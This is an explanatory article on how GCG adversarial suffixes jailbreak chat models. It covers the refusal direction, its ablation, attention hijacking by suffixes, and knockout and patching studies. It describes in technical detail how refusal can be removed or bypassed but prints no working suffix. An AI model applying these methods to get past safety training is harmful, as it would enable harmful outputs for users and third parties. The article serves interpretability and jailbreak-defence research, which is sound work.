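# How adversarial suffixes draw attention away from harmful requests and weaken the refusal direction in language models

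## What are the refusal direction, attention heads and adversarial suffixes?

An adversarial suffix is a string of characters, usually unreadable, that makes a chat model comply with a harmful request it would otherwise refuse. A search program produces the string, and an attacker adds it to the end of the request. For example, a safety-trained model asked for a phishing email declines, typically with a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", but it writes the email when the same request is followed by an effective suffix.

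An adversarial suffix leaves the request and the model's weights unchanged, so it must change the computation between request and reply. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, have proposed an explanation involving a direction in the model's internal vectors that controls refusal and the attention heads that write to that direction. Evaluating this explanation requires some knowledge of how a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current chat models, carries information from the request to the reply.

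### Tokens, templates and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, such as a short word, part of a longer one or a punctuation mark. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. To write a reply, the software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this for each new token.

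Chat software also wraps each user message in a chat template, which uses special tokens to mark whose turn it is. In the Qwen chat models, for example, the user's message is followed by a marker that ends the user's turn, a line break, a marker that opens a new turn, the word "assistant" and another line break. These are called the final template tokens. Much of the research on refusal focuses on them because the model can use the whole request at these positions, and it predicts the first word of its reply from the last one. The tokens are also the same for every request, so if the model's internal state at these positions differs between a request for a cake recipe and a request for malware, the difference comes from earlier positions.

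That internal state is a vector, a list of numbers, one vector for each token position. It starts out as the token's embedding, which the model looks up in a table, and then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to it twice. The attention block adds a vector that it computes from this position and all earlier ones, and the MLP block, a small feed-forward network, adds a vector that it computes from this position alone:

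x̃(i) = x(i) + Attention(x(1), …, x(i))

x(i) in the next layer = x̃(i) + MLP(x̃(i))

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. (The formulas leave out positional information and normalisation, which rescales the vector before each block.) Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that every component only adds to the stream, so the final vector is the embedding plus the outputs of all attention heads and MLP blocks. This makes the stream convenient to study, because researchers can calculate how much each component contributes to any quantity that depends linearly on it.

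### How an attention head works

An attention block contains several attention heads side by side. Heads are the only parts of the model that move information from one token position to another. At position i, a head computes

output(i) = Σ weight(i, j) · W x(j), summed over all positions j ≤ i

W is a matrix specific to the head and fixed by training. It determines what the head copies from the vector at position j and the form it takes at position i. The attention weight, weight(i, j), is the share of position i's attention that goes to position j.

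The recipe for the weights goes back to *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. From x(i) the head derives a short vector, the query, and from each x(j) another short vector, the key. The dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their number of entries, gives a score for the pair. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights:

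weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σ exp(score(i, k)), summed over all positions k ≤ i

Each weight at a position is one exponential divided by the sum of all the exponentials, so the weights are positive and add up to 1.

A head therefore has a fixed total amount of attention to divide among tokens. Suppose that at the last template token the exponentiated scores of the request's tokens add up to 9 and those of all other tokens add up to 1. The request gets 90 per cent of the head's attention. If appended tokens add another 10 to the total, the request's share drops to 9/20, or 45 per cent, even though its own scores haven't changed.

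The condition j ≤ i in both sums is the causal mask. A language model learns by predicting each token from the ones before it, and a head with access to later positions could copy the next token instead of predicting it. *Introduction to Transformers* (2023) describes the usual implementation, in which the model adds a large negative number to the score of every later position before the softmax, which drives the weight there to zero.

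Because the suffix comes after the request, the mask prevents it from changing the residual stream at the request's tokens in any layer. The suffix can affect only its own positions and later ones, and until the reply begins, the only later ones are the final template tokens.

### Finding the refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, asked whether refusal depends on one direction in the residual stream. A direction is a vector of length 1 with as many entries as the stream. Their question builds on a widely held hypothesis that models represent concepts, such as a text's sentiment or language, as directions, and that the stream has a large component along a direction when the concept applies.

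Their method is a difference of means. They took 128 harmful instructions from published collections and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and recorded the stream at every layer l and every final template token i. For each combination they computed

r(i, l) = mean of x(i, l) over harmful prompts − mean of x(i, l) over harmless prompts

The averaging cancels out whatever is specific to a single prompt. In Llama-3 8B, an open model from Meta, it produces 160 candidate vectors, one for each combination of the model's 32 layers and the five final template tokens.

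Arditi and colleagues chose among the candidates by testing each one on 32 further harmful and 32 further harmless prompts. They measured the probability that the reply would begin with a token the model usually uses to open refusals (for Llama-3, just "I", as in "I cannot"), which did not require generating full replies. They then converted this probability to log-odds, which are positive when a refusal is more likely than not. They selected the candidate whose removal from the stream gave the lowest log-odds on harmful prompts, subject to three conditions. Adding the candidate had to induce refusal on harmless prompts, and removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless prompts nearly unchanged. The candidate also could not come from the last fifth of the layers, where a direction may only promote or block the word "I" in the output.

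In nine of the 13 models Arditi and colleagues studied, the selected refusal direction came from the last template token. In Llama-3 8B, it came from layer 12 at the first template token, which marks the end of the user's turn. The selection method is fairly heuristic, as they acknowledge. They regard their result as an existence proof and leave better extraction methods to others.

### What happens when the direction is removed or added

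A difference in means shows only a correlation. Harmful and harmless prompts also differ in topic and phrasing, and the vector could reflect any of these differences. The group's earlier post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* (April 2024), explains how to test whether the vector controls refusal. If many kinds of harmful prompt activate one "should refuse" feature, and refusal depends on that feature, then removing it should prevent refusal and adding it should make the model refuse harmless prompts.

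For the erasure they replaced the stream x by

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

where r̂ is the chosen vector scaled to length 1. The dot product r̂ · x measures how much of x lies along r̂. The formula subtracts that amount and leaves everything at right angles to r̂ as it was. Arditi and colleagues did this at every layer and every token position, after each attention and each MLP block, so that no component could put the direction back.

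They tested 13 open chat models from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3), ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on the 100 harmful instructions in the JailbreakBench test set. Unmodified, the models refused nearly all of them. Removing the direction sharply lowered refusal rates, and the models produced answers that Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, classified as unsafe. The classifier was used because the refusal rate is a crude measure, which counts a reply as a refusal if it contains one of a dozen stock phrases. For example, when asked for irrefutable proof that the Earth is flat, one edited model explained that the Earth is round, which is neither a refusal nor harmful.

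For the injection, they added r at its full length, only at the layer it came from, while the models answered 100 harmless instructions. The models now refused these as well. Gemma 7B, a Google model, refused to answer a question about the health benefits of yoga, saying yoga could be dangerous, and to list five books on machine learning, saying that would be unethical. The size of the effect varied a good deal between models. On the harmless validation prompts, the average log-odds of refusal rose to 7.7 in Llama-3 8B but only to 0.13, barely better than even odds, in the 70-billion-parameter version.

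Erasing the refusal direction seems to do too little general damage to explain why models stop refusing. Arditi and colleagues built the erasure permanently into the weights, which is mathematically equivalent, and ran the edited models on standard benchmarks. Scores fell by less than 1 per cent on average, in most cases no more than noise, though Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points on a set of school mathematics problems. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, where all 13 models lost between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Its questions touch on conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, so a less cautious model might answer them differently.

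On 159 requests from HarmBench, another collection of harmful instructions, the edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers 79.9 per cent of the time without a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), but only 22.6 per cent of the time with its default system prompt, which tells it at some length to be safe. The edited Qwen 7B stayed between 74 and 80 per cent with or without a system prompt, even when given Llama-2's. In Llama-2, at least, explicit instructions seem able to cause refusal even after the refusal direction is removed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that refusal depends on that direction alone.

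The refusal direction is named for its effect on the model's behavior. Arditi and colleagues point out that the vector may equally well represent "harm" or "danger", or something people have no word for. This matters for understanding adversarial suffixes, because a suffix might stop the model from representing a request as harmful, or it might leave that representation in place and remove only the tendency to refuse.

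Later work has also found other directions that control refusal. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to find several directions that control refusal independently of one another, as well as cones of such directions, with up to five dimensions in every model they tested. (A cone is the set of all weighted sums of a few basis vectors with no negative weights; here every direction inside it works as a refusal direction.) Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, extracted separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions that lack necessary information, and found them geometrically distinct. Yet adding any one of them raised refusals of harmful and benign prompts in much the same proportion. An experiment that tracks only the difference-of-means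 direction therefore tracks one effective way to control refusal and may miss others.

### What a suffix search optimises

Most of the suffixes in this line of research come from greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model as likely as possible to begin its reply with a phrase agreeing to the request. The objective doesn't cover the rest of the reply, but Zou and colleagues found that a model that begins by agreeing usually goes on to fulfill the request.

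This objective depends only on the model's output probabilities and includes no term for refusal directions or attention. Zou and colleagues also could not have had Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction in mind, because that work came out the following year. If GCG suffixes suppress the refusal direction or draw attention away from the request, the search arrived at those effects without being designed to produce them.

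The model predicts the first word of its reply at the last template token, and the probabilities at that position sum to 1, so a suffix that makes "Sure" very likely must make "I cannot" unlikely. This could happen inside the model in several ways. The component along the refusal direction could shrink. Late layers could promote the affirmative words directly while that component remains in place. Or the suffix could disrupt the residual stream so much that the refusal signal weakens along with many others. GCG's objective scores all of these the same, so distinguishing them requires measurements inside the model.

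### Projection, cosine similarity and direct feature attribution

The simplest such measurement is r̂ · x, the projection of the stream x onto the refusal direction r̂. The removal formula uses the same number. Cosine similarity is this projection divided by the length of x. It ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how closely x aligns with the refusal direction, regardless of the length of x.

Direct feature attribution projects a single component's output, rather than the whole residual stream, onto a direction. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) coined the term in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* for a method of tracing learned features back to individual heads. Arditi and colleagues applied it to the refusal direction in a first experiment on how suffixes work. Because the stream is a sum, the attributions of all the components (counting the embedding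 as one) add up to the projection of the whole. A head's output is also a sum over source positions, so its attribution can be split by token, with token j contributing weight(i, j) times r̂ · W x(j). *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) uses the same split to trace a model's factual answers to parts of the prompt.

A toy case with two dimensions shows how the measures relate. Let the refusal direction be (1, 0). One head at the last template token attends to two tokens. The first is part of the request, and its transformed vector W x(j) is (5, 0), which lies along the refusal direction. The second is outside the request, and its transformed vector is (0, 5). Everything else in the model contributes (−1, 3). With attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the head's output is 0.8 · (5, 0) + 0.2 · (0, 5) = (4, 1), and the stream is (4, 1) + (−1, 3) = (3, 4), a vector of length 5. The second row of the table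 moves some attention from the request to the other token. The third row uses the original weights but adds (0, 8) from an unrelated component.

| Case | Head's output | Stream | Head's attribution | Projection | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 0.8 and 0.2 | (4, 1) | (3, 4) | 4 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Weights 0.6 and 0.4 | (3, 2) | (2, 5) | 3 | 2 | 0.37 |
| Weights 0.8 and 0.2, plus (0, 8) from elsewhere | (4, 1) | (3, 12) | 4 | 3 | 0.24 |

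When attention moves away from the request, all three measures fall. In the third row, the head writes as much refusal as it did at the start and the projection is unchanged, but the cosine similarity is the lowest of the three rows because the vector has grown in another direction. A drop in cosine similarity can therefore come from a weaker refusal signal or from growth of the stream in other directions, and reporting only cosines does not distinguish the two. Cosine similarity is still useful to measure because the model rescales the stream to a standard length before each block, so later components respond to something closer to the cosine than to the raw projection.

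Direct feature attribution misses a head's indirect effects on refusal. If a head writes nothing along the refusal direction but passes on information that a later MLP block turns into refusal, its attribution is zero, however much the model's refusal depends on it. Attention weights alone are even less informative because, as Ferrando and colleagues note, they don't reflect the size of the vectors they multiply. The second token in the example, which has a weight of 0.2, would contribute nothing to refusal even at 0.9.

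## What does a suffix do to the refusal direction and the heads that write it?

Arditi and colleagues used cosine similarity and direct feature attribution to study how an adversarial suffix affects Qwen 1.8B Chat, the smallest of their 13 models. They generated 100 suffixes with GCG, each 20 tokens long, and used one effective suffix throughout the experiment. The suffix follows the request in the user's turn and comes before the five final template tokens. They took the model's refusal direction from the last of these five tokens, the line break after "assistant", at layer 15 of 24.

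They ran the model on 128 harmful instructions, three times each: with the instruction alone, with the adversarial suffix after it, and with a new random suffix of the same length for each instruction. They used 128 harmless instructions as a baseline. In every run they recorded the residual stream at the last template token and computed its cosine similarity to the refusal direction.

The random suffixes are a necessary control because adding any 20 tokens changes the computation a little. The extra tokens move the request further from the template tokens and take up some attention. If these effects were enough to weaken the refusal signal, a random suffix would weaken it too.

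The cosine similarity with the refusal direction was high for plain harmful instructions and stayed high with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless instructions. That level is probably low, since Arditi, answering questions under the group's April 2024 post, noted that most harmless prompts have a projection of roughly zero onto the refusal direction, while harmful ones have a large positive projection. Along this direction, then, the model's state just before it answers an attacked request is hard to distinguish from its state just before it answers a harmless one.

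Arditi's answers also make it less likely that the cosine fell only because the vector grew longer. He reported that, in the same comparison, the adversarial suffix heavily suppressed the projection at the final template tokens, even relative to a random suffix of equal length. But he gave no figures and didn't name the model.

Random strings are also a fairly weak control for the successful optimised suffix in this experiment. GCG suffixes that fail to make the model comply would be a stricter control, because they come from the same search and would share any other properties it gives a string.

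### Eight heads that write the refusal signal

The group first looked for a refusal "circuit" by testing heads and neurons one at a time. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* reports that they found its rough outline but struggled to learn much from it, so they studied directions instead. Direct feature attribution returns to individual components, this time using a direction whose effect on behavior is already known.

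Arditi and colleagues ran Qwen 1.8B Chat on the harmful instructions, projected the outputs of individual components onto the refusal direction, and studied the eight attention heads with the highest values. These are about 2 per cent of the model's 384 heads.

When the adversarial suffix followed the instruction, these eight heads wrote far less along the refusal direction than they did with no suffix or a random one. This measurement is a projection, so growth of the residual stream in other directions can't explain the drop. Arditi and colleagues also found that these heads normally attend mostly to the instruction, which holds the harmful content, but that the adversarial suffix shifts their attention from the instruction to itself. They call this effect hijacking.

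The eight heads were chosen for their high scores under one condition, so they would tend to score lower under almost any other, just as the best performers in one exam tend to do a little worse in the next. The random suffixes guard against this, since the same heads wrote much more with a random string than with the adversarial one. But measuring eight heads doesn't show how much of the total drop they account for, because the other 376 heads and the 24 MLP blocks also write to the stream, and many small losses there could add up to a large one.

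Arditi reported that in earlier experiments on a different model, Llama-2 7B Chat, patching just six heads at a single token position was enough to induce refusal. Yet when the group switched off the refusal heads on a harmful prompt, or replaced their outputs with those from a harmless prompt, the model still refused strongly. Arditi concluded that other pathways can trigger refusal without these heads. If Qwen 1.8B has such pathways too, a suffix that switched off only the top eight heads would not be enough to stop the model from refusing.

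### What the causal mask rules out

The causal mask prevents the suffix from changing any vector at the request tokens, so the loss of refusal signal must happen at later positions. This holds at every layer, because each layer computes its output at a request token only from vectors at that token and earlier ones, which the suffix has not affected. The argument assumes that the tokenizer splits the request the same way with and without the suffix.

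Arditi reported that the projection onto the refusal direction is high at the tokens of a harmful instruction, and exactly as high when a suffix follows. The suffix lowers the projection at the final template tokens. He took this as a sign that the suffix blocks the transfer of the refusal signal from the request to the template tokens. He also suggested that a monitor could flag harmful text, with or without a suffix, by measuring the projection at many positions and not only at the end of the prompt.

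The argument also applies to single heads. A request token j adds weight(i, j) · r̂ · W x(j) to what a head writes along the refusal direction at position i. Training fixes W, and the causal mask keeps the suffix from changing x(j), so the suffix can't change r̂ · W x(j), the amount that the token writes per unit of attention. (*Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), which traces a refusal direction back through the heads, expresses the same amount as the dot product of x(j) with a fixed vector in the head's input space.) A suffix can therefore change the signal that a head copies directly from the request only by changing how much attention the request's tokens get.

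Heads also copy from other tokens, and the suffix has more influence over what they copy there. Its own tokens can contribute to a head's output even if the string is gibberish. They come after the request and can attend to it, so the vectors at their positions may well carry information about it, including some of the refusal signal.

The final template tokens also matter because the last one attends to the four before it. The marker that ends the user's turn may pick up the refusal signal from the request in one layer, and a head at the last template token may copy it from the marker in a later layer. A suffix that draws the marker's attention away from the request then weakens the signal that reaches the last token, even if the later head's attention weights don't change.

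An MLP block's output at a template token can change only after some attention head has brought in different information, so all of a suffix's influence on the reply has to pass through attention, however the suffix works. Arditi and colleagues found more specifically that the suffix takes attention away from the request in heads that write the refusal signal.

None of this applies to adversarial strings placed before the request, because they can change the vectors on the request. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) reports successful attacks of this kind on a Llama model. In these attacks, the tokens of the target reply still attended mainly to the request at most layers, so an attack can evidently get past refusal without drawing attention away from the request.

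### How lost attention lowers the signal

The softmax formula shows how the old weights change when new tokens join the sum. Let Z be the sum of the exponentiated scores of all the tokens that were there without the suffix, and Zₛ the sum for the suffix tokens. The weight of an old token used to be exp(score)/Z and is now exp(score)/(Z + Zₛ). If the old scores stay the same, the suffix gets a share s = Zₛ/(Z + Zₛ) of the attention, and every old weight shrinks by the same factor, 1 − s. A head that used to write an amount R along the refusal direction now writes

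R′ = (1 − s) · R + s · u

where u is the average amount that the suffix tokens write per unit of attention.

Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on the request's tokens and 0.2 on neutral tokens. Each request token contributes 5 units along the refusal direction per unit of attention, and the neutral tokens contribute nothing, so the head writes 0.8 · 5 = 4.0 along that direction. A suffix then takes 0.7 of the attention, leaving 0.3 of it for the other tokens in the same proportions as before. The request's weight drops to 0.8 · 0.3 = 0.24, and its contribution drops to 0.24 · 5 = 1.2.

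The head's total output depends on what the suffix tokens write. If they are neutral, the total is 1.2. This is dilution, because the suffix only takes attention away from the tokens that signal refusal. If the suffix tokens write −1 per unit of attention, they subtract 0.7 and the total falls to 0.5. This is opposition, because the suffix also pushes the residual stream away from refusal. The table also includes a neutral random suffix that takes a tenth of the attention.

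| Case | Weight on request | Weight on neutral tokens | Weight on suffix | Amount written along the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 0.80 | 0.20 | none | 4.0 |
| Random suffix, neutral | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 3.6 |
| Adversarial suffix, neutral (dilution) | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 1.2 |
| Adversarial suffix, writes −1 (opposition) | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.5 |

The numbers are made up, but they show how two strings of the same length can have very different effects. Raising the suffix tokens' share of the attention from a tenth to seven tenths requires multiplying their exponentiated scores by 21, which takes an increase of about 3 in each token's score.

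Dilution can shrink a positive signal but never turn it negative, and the signal reaches zero only if the suffix takes all of the attention. With opposition, the head in the example writes nothing when the suffix has 80 per cent of the attention, and writes against refusal when the suffix has more. A fall all the way to the harmless level, as in Qwen 1.8B, does not require opposition, because dilution can happen more than once. If the signal goes from the request to the turn marker and from there to the last template token, and each step keeps 30 per cent of it, only 9 per cent arrives.

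### When the query changes as well

All of this assumes that the old tokens keep their scores. The mask guarantees that the keys on the request stay the same, but the query belongs to the template token, which comes after the suffix. In the first layer it's still the same, because it comes straight from the token's embedding. (Even there the scores can shift slightly in a model that encodes relative position, since the template token has moved 20 places further from the request. A random suffix of equal length moves it just as far.)

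The assumption fails from the second layer on, because the vector at the template token then includes whatever the first layer's heads copied from the suffix, and the next query comes from that vector. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) describes how, in general, one head's output can change where later heads attend. In Qwen 1.8B the refusal direction comes from layer 15, so a suffix can alter the query in many earlier layers.

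A changed query can lower the request's scores as well as raise the suffix's. In the example, the suffix gets its 70 per cent share if the exponentiated scores total 8 for the request, 2 for the neutral tokens and 23.3 for the suffix. If a changed query cuts the request's total to 2, the request's weight falls to 0.07 and the head writes 0.37. The suffix's share rises to 85 per cent, and the formula with u = 0 gives 0.59 for that share. Someone who knew only the share might think the gap arose because the suffix tokens were writing against the refusal direction, although they are still neutral.

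A changed query can also shift a head's attention within the request, say from "phishing" to "write an". The head then writes less along the refusal direction, even if its total attention to the request stays the same. So total attention to the request isn't enough to predict a head's output in the layers that matter most here.

### Telling dilution from opposition

Splitting direct feature attribution by source token, as Kissane and colleagues do, can separate dilution from opposition. The contributions of the suffix tokens alone sum to s · u. For a given head, a sum close to zero means dilution, and a clearly negative sum means opposition. The test remains valid when the query changes, because it uses the attention weights the model produced under attack.

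Arditi and colleagues report how much the eight heads write in total and how their attention divides between instruction and suffix. Both results are consistent with either dilution or opposition. The term "hijacking" doesn't distinguish between the two either, because it describes where the attention goes, not what the heads pick up there.

In a larger study of GCG suffixes, *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) split attention outputs by source token in this way. Their formula measures how much a group of tokens contributes along any chosen direction, which could be the refusal direction, but their main score uses the direction of the attention layer's whole output at the last template token. A high score therefore means that the suffix supplies most of the layer's output at that token, whatever the direction of that output. They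 acknowledge that their analysis concerns magnitude, and they leave to future work which directions the suffix amplifies and what role the MLP blocks play.

More recent evidence is consistent with opposition but does not establish it. *From Stories to Features* (2026) compares the activations of many concept vectors at the final template token before and after adding a suffix from Faster-GCG, a variant of the original search. Across models, the suffixes shifted the representation toward concepts opposed to safety, such as harmful-content generation and secret disclosure. Dilution could produce some of this shift too, because losing a refusal signal would by itself raise the projection onto any direction that points partly away from refusal. The comparison also covers the whole residual stream, without a breakdown by head or source token. Some of the new content may come from MLP blocks that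 respond to the missing refusal signal, and some may reflect that the model is about to comply.

In the early Llama-2 experiments, the model still refused when the refusal heads were switched off, but it stopped refusing when the average refusal signal extracted from those heads was subtracted. Switching the heads off is like diluting their signal to nothing, so dilution in those heads alone wasn't enough. This is only a hint about how suffixes work, because a suffix can draw attention away from the request in all heads at once, including those on the other pathways.

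### What the experiment leaves open

Arditi and colleagues say that their analysis of suffixes covers only one model and one suffix. All 128 instructions were tested with the same suffix, so a pattern that appears on every one of them could still be peculiar to that suffix. Choosing an effective suffix out of 100 is reasonable for a first study, because there is little point in explaining an attack that fails, but it doesn't show how typical the suffix is. Others from the same search might succeed with much less effect on these heads.

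The experiment also observes attention without intervening on it. When a head's attention weights on the request shrink, the request's contribution to that head's output shrinks as a matter of arithmetic, but whether the change in eight heads affects the model's reply is an empirical question. Arditi and colleagues had shown that erasing the refusal direction makes models comply, so a suffix plausibly works by suppressing that direction. The attention shift in these heads could still be a by-product of an attack that succeeds in some other way. Restoring the heads' normal attention while the suffix is still there, and checking whether refusal returns, would help test this. Ben-Tov and colleagues later ran related tests, blocking attention to the suffix and copying activations from successful attacks into failed ones.

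In the April 2024 post, the group also acknowledged that they did not fully understand how a model computes the refusal direction from harmful text. It is therefore unclear whether the eight heads mostly copy a finished signal from the request or combine several weaker signals, some of which may reach them through other template tokens. If the signal is already finished on the request, a suffix can disrupt only the copying, but if it forms at the template tokens, a suffix can disrupt any step in the process.

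Arditi and colleagues chose heads for their contribution to refusal and don't report whether the suffixes also shifted the attention of heads unrelated to refusal. A suffix might take most of the attention in nearly every head at the template tokens. Heads that carry the request's topic or language would then also attend less to the request, and the refusal signal would be one of many to weaken. Alternatively, the other heads might attend to the request much as before, which would mean that the search had found a suffix whose keys match the queries of the refusal heads in particular. Plotting the attention of heads with little direct effect on refusal, with the same suffixes and instructions, would help distinguish these cases.

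## Is the captured attention what makes the attack work?

Arditi and colleagues observed one suffix drawing the attention of eight heads, but they did not intervene on that attention. Ben-Tov and colleagues intervened on it and studied many more suffixes. They used GCG to produce 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small open chat model from Google, and combined each with 741 harmful instructions, for nearly 900,000 prompts. They also ran checks on two other open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B from Alibaba and Llama-3.1-8B from Meta.

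Ben-Tov and colleagues wanted to know why some GCG suffixes work on only a few requests while others work on many that were not used in the search. They call how broadly a suffix works its universality, which can be expressed as the fraction of harmful requests on which it succeeds. With 741 instructions, the standard error of that fraction is less than two percentage points, so a gap of ten or twenty points between two suffixes is very unlikely to be due to chance.

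The weak suffixes also provide the stricter control that the eight-head experiment lacked, because they come from the same search as the strong ones.

### Blocking attention to the suffix

In an attention knockout, researchers stop one group of positions from attending to another and see whether the model behaves differently. They usually block attention before the softmax, as the causal mask does, so the softmax divides the same total attention among the remaining positions.

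Ben-Tov and colleagues took successful attacks and stopped the final template tokens from attending to the suffix. Nearly all the attacks then failed, even though the tokens of the reply could still attend to the suffix. They therefore describe the mechanism behind GCG as shallow, because it depends on information reaching a handful of positions just before the reply, and critical, because the attack rarely works without it.

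Part of this result follows from the architecture. The suffix can influence the template tokens only through attention, so a knockout covering every head in every layer leaves those tokens as they would be without the suffix, apart from small effects of their shifted position. The reply then begins as it would for the plain request, usually with a refusal, and this would be true of any suffix, however it worked.

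In a variant of the experiment that avoids this problem, Ben-Tov and colleagues started the reply with an affirmation and left the model to continue it. Most of the attacks still failed under the knockout. If the template tokens mattered only because they determine the first word, the knockout should have had little effect, since the first words were already in place.

The template tokens must therefore affect more than the opening of the reply. Each new reply token can attend to them, and under attack they may hold a weaker refusal signal than usual. When the knockout restores their normal state, the reply tokens can copy the refusal signal again, and the model can refuse even after starting to agree. Zou and colleagues had found that a model that begins by agreeing usually complies with the request, but in their attacks the suffix had produced the agreement and was still influencing the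 template tokens. The knockout suggests that this continuing influence accounts for much of the continued compliance.

Some attacks still worked after the knockout when the reply began with an affirmation. The affirmation may have been enough by itself, or information from the suffix may have reached the reply tokens directly. Measuring how often the same affirmation works without a suffix would help distinguish these explanations.

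The knockout can't distinguish dilution from opposition because blocking attention to the suffix both restores attention to the request and removes the suffix's own content. Either change could explain why refusal recovers. In the previous section's example, the head's output returns to 4.0 units whether the suffix was neutral or wrote against refusal.

### Copying attention outputs into failed attacks

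The knockout tests whether the suffix's influence on the template tokens is necessary for the attacks to work. To test whether it is also sufficient, Ben-Tov and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces activations in one run of a model with activations from another. For 300 matched pairs of a successful and a failed attack, they replaced the attention layers' outputs at the final template tokens in the failed run with those from the same positions in the successful run. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

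This works because the template tokens are the same in every prompt, so each position in one run has an exact counterpart in the other. It also means that only the attention outputs can make the residual stream at these positions differ between the two runs. Patching every layer must therefore make the whole stream at the template tokens identical to that of the successful attack, which makes the prediction of the first word identical too.

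The rest of the reply is not determined in this way, because from the second word on, the reply tokens can attend to the failed suffix but never to the effective one. Most of the patched attacks still produced harmful replies, so the changes an effective suffix makes to the template tokens are usually enough for the attack to work. The attacks that patching did not restore may have depended on something that reply tokens take directly from the effective suffix.

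GCG also produced the failed suffixes, so the patch isolates a difference between successful and failed optimised strings. Together, the patch and knockout results are good evidence that GCG attacks succeed mainly through the information the template tokens receive from the suffix.

It is less clear that adversarial suffixes succeed by capturing attention. Patching an attention output transfers both the attention weights and the copied vectors. A successful suffix might differ from a failed one because the template tokens attend to it more, because they copy something different from it, or both. A more direct test would patch only the attention weights and leave the model's own vectors in place. If the failed attacks then succeeded, the attention weights would be responsible, and if they still failed, the content of the suffix's vectors would matter more.

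### The dominance score

Ben-Tov and colleagues approached the question of how much the template tokens take in from the suffix by splitting each attention layer's output by source token. At template position i, source token j contributes

c(j) = Σ weightₕ(i, j) · Wₕ x(j), summed over all heads h in the layer

and the layer's whole output y is the sum of c(j) over all source tokens. The dominance score of a group of tokens T, such as the suffix, is

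dominance(T) = Σ c(j) · y / |y|², summed over the tokens j in T

Dividing the dot product of a group's contribution and the layer's output y by the length of y gives the length of the contribution along y. Dividing by the length of y again gives the group's share of the output, so the scores of all groups add up to 1. A suffix with a score of 0.7 supplies 70 per cent of what the layer adds to the template token, measured along y.

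Unlike attention weights, the score accounts for the size of the copied vectors. However, the shares can be negative or greater than 1. If the suffix contributes (4, 0) and the request contributes (−1, 0), the output is (3, 0), so the suffix scores 1.33 and the request scores −0.33. A negative score means that a group's contribution points against the layer's overall output.

Dominance doesn't measure the direction of that output. The table shows three made-up suffixes in the same layer, with the refusal direction again at (1, 0). Only the request and the suffix contribute to the output, and the request contributes (3, 0) each time.

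| Suffix's contribution | Layer's output | Dominance of suffix | Dominance of request | Amount written along the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 3) | (9, 3) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 9 |
| (0, 4.6) | (3, 4.6) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 3 |
| (−2, 3) | (1, 3) | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1 |

All three suffixes have a dominance of 0.70. The suffix in the top row strengthens refusal, the middle one doesn't affect it, and the bottom one cancels two thirds of the request's signal. The dominance score alone therefore doesn't show whether a suffix makes the model more or less likely to refuse.

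The example holds the request's contribution fixed, but a real suffix would shrink it by taking attention from the request. This raises the suffix's share even if the suffix itself contributes little. A high dominance score can therefore reflect a large contribution from the suffix, a small one from everything else, or both.

Ben-Tov and colleagues used this measure to compare six types of suffix, including GCG. GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the other types. A suffix therefore doesn't get a high score just because it sits between the request and the template, close to the tokens that attend to it. Ben-Tov and colleagues describe GCG as "irregularly and aggressively" hijacking contextualisation, the process by which a token's vector takes in information from the tokens before it.

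### More universal suffixes are stronger hijackers

If hijacking helps an attack succeed, suffixes that hijack more strongly should work on more requests. Ben-Tov and colleagues found that they do. Across the GCG suffixes, dominance at layer 20 of Gemma2-2B had a correlation of 0.55 with universality. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.) Layer 20 had the highest correlation of the model's 26 layers, and choosing the highest inflates the figure somewhat. But with 1,200 suffixes, chance alone moves a correlation of this size by only about 0.02, so the choice of layer can't account for the correlation.

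Ben-Tov and colleagues found that suffixes that work on many requests are stronger hijackers even on the requests where they fail. They looked at failed attacks alone, where the model never complied, because causation might run the other way. Perhaps the template tokens attend more to the suffix because the model is already on course to comply. Universal suffixes succeed more often, so they would then have higher average dominance even if dominance didn't help them succeed.

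Hijacking therefore looks like a property of the suffix, present whether or not the attack succeeds, which makes it a plausible cause of success. But strong hijacking is not enough on its own, because the model refused despite strong hijacking by these universal suffixes.

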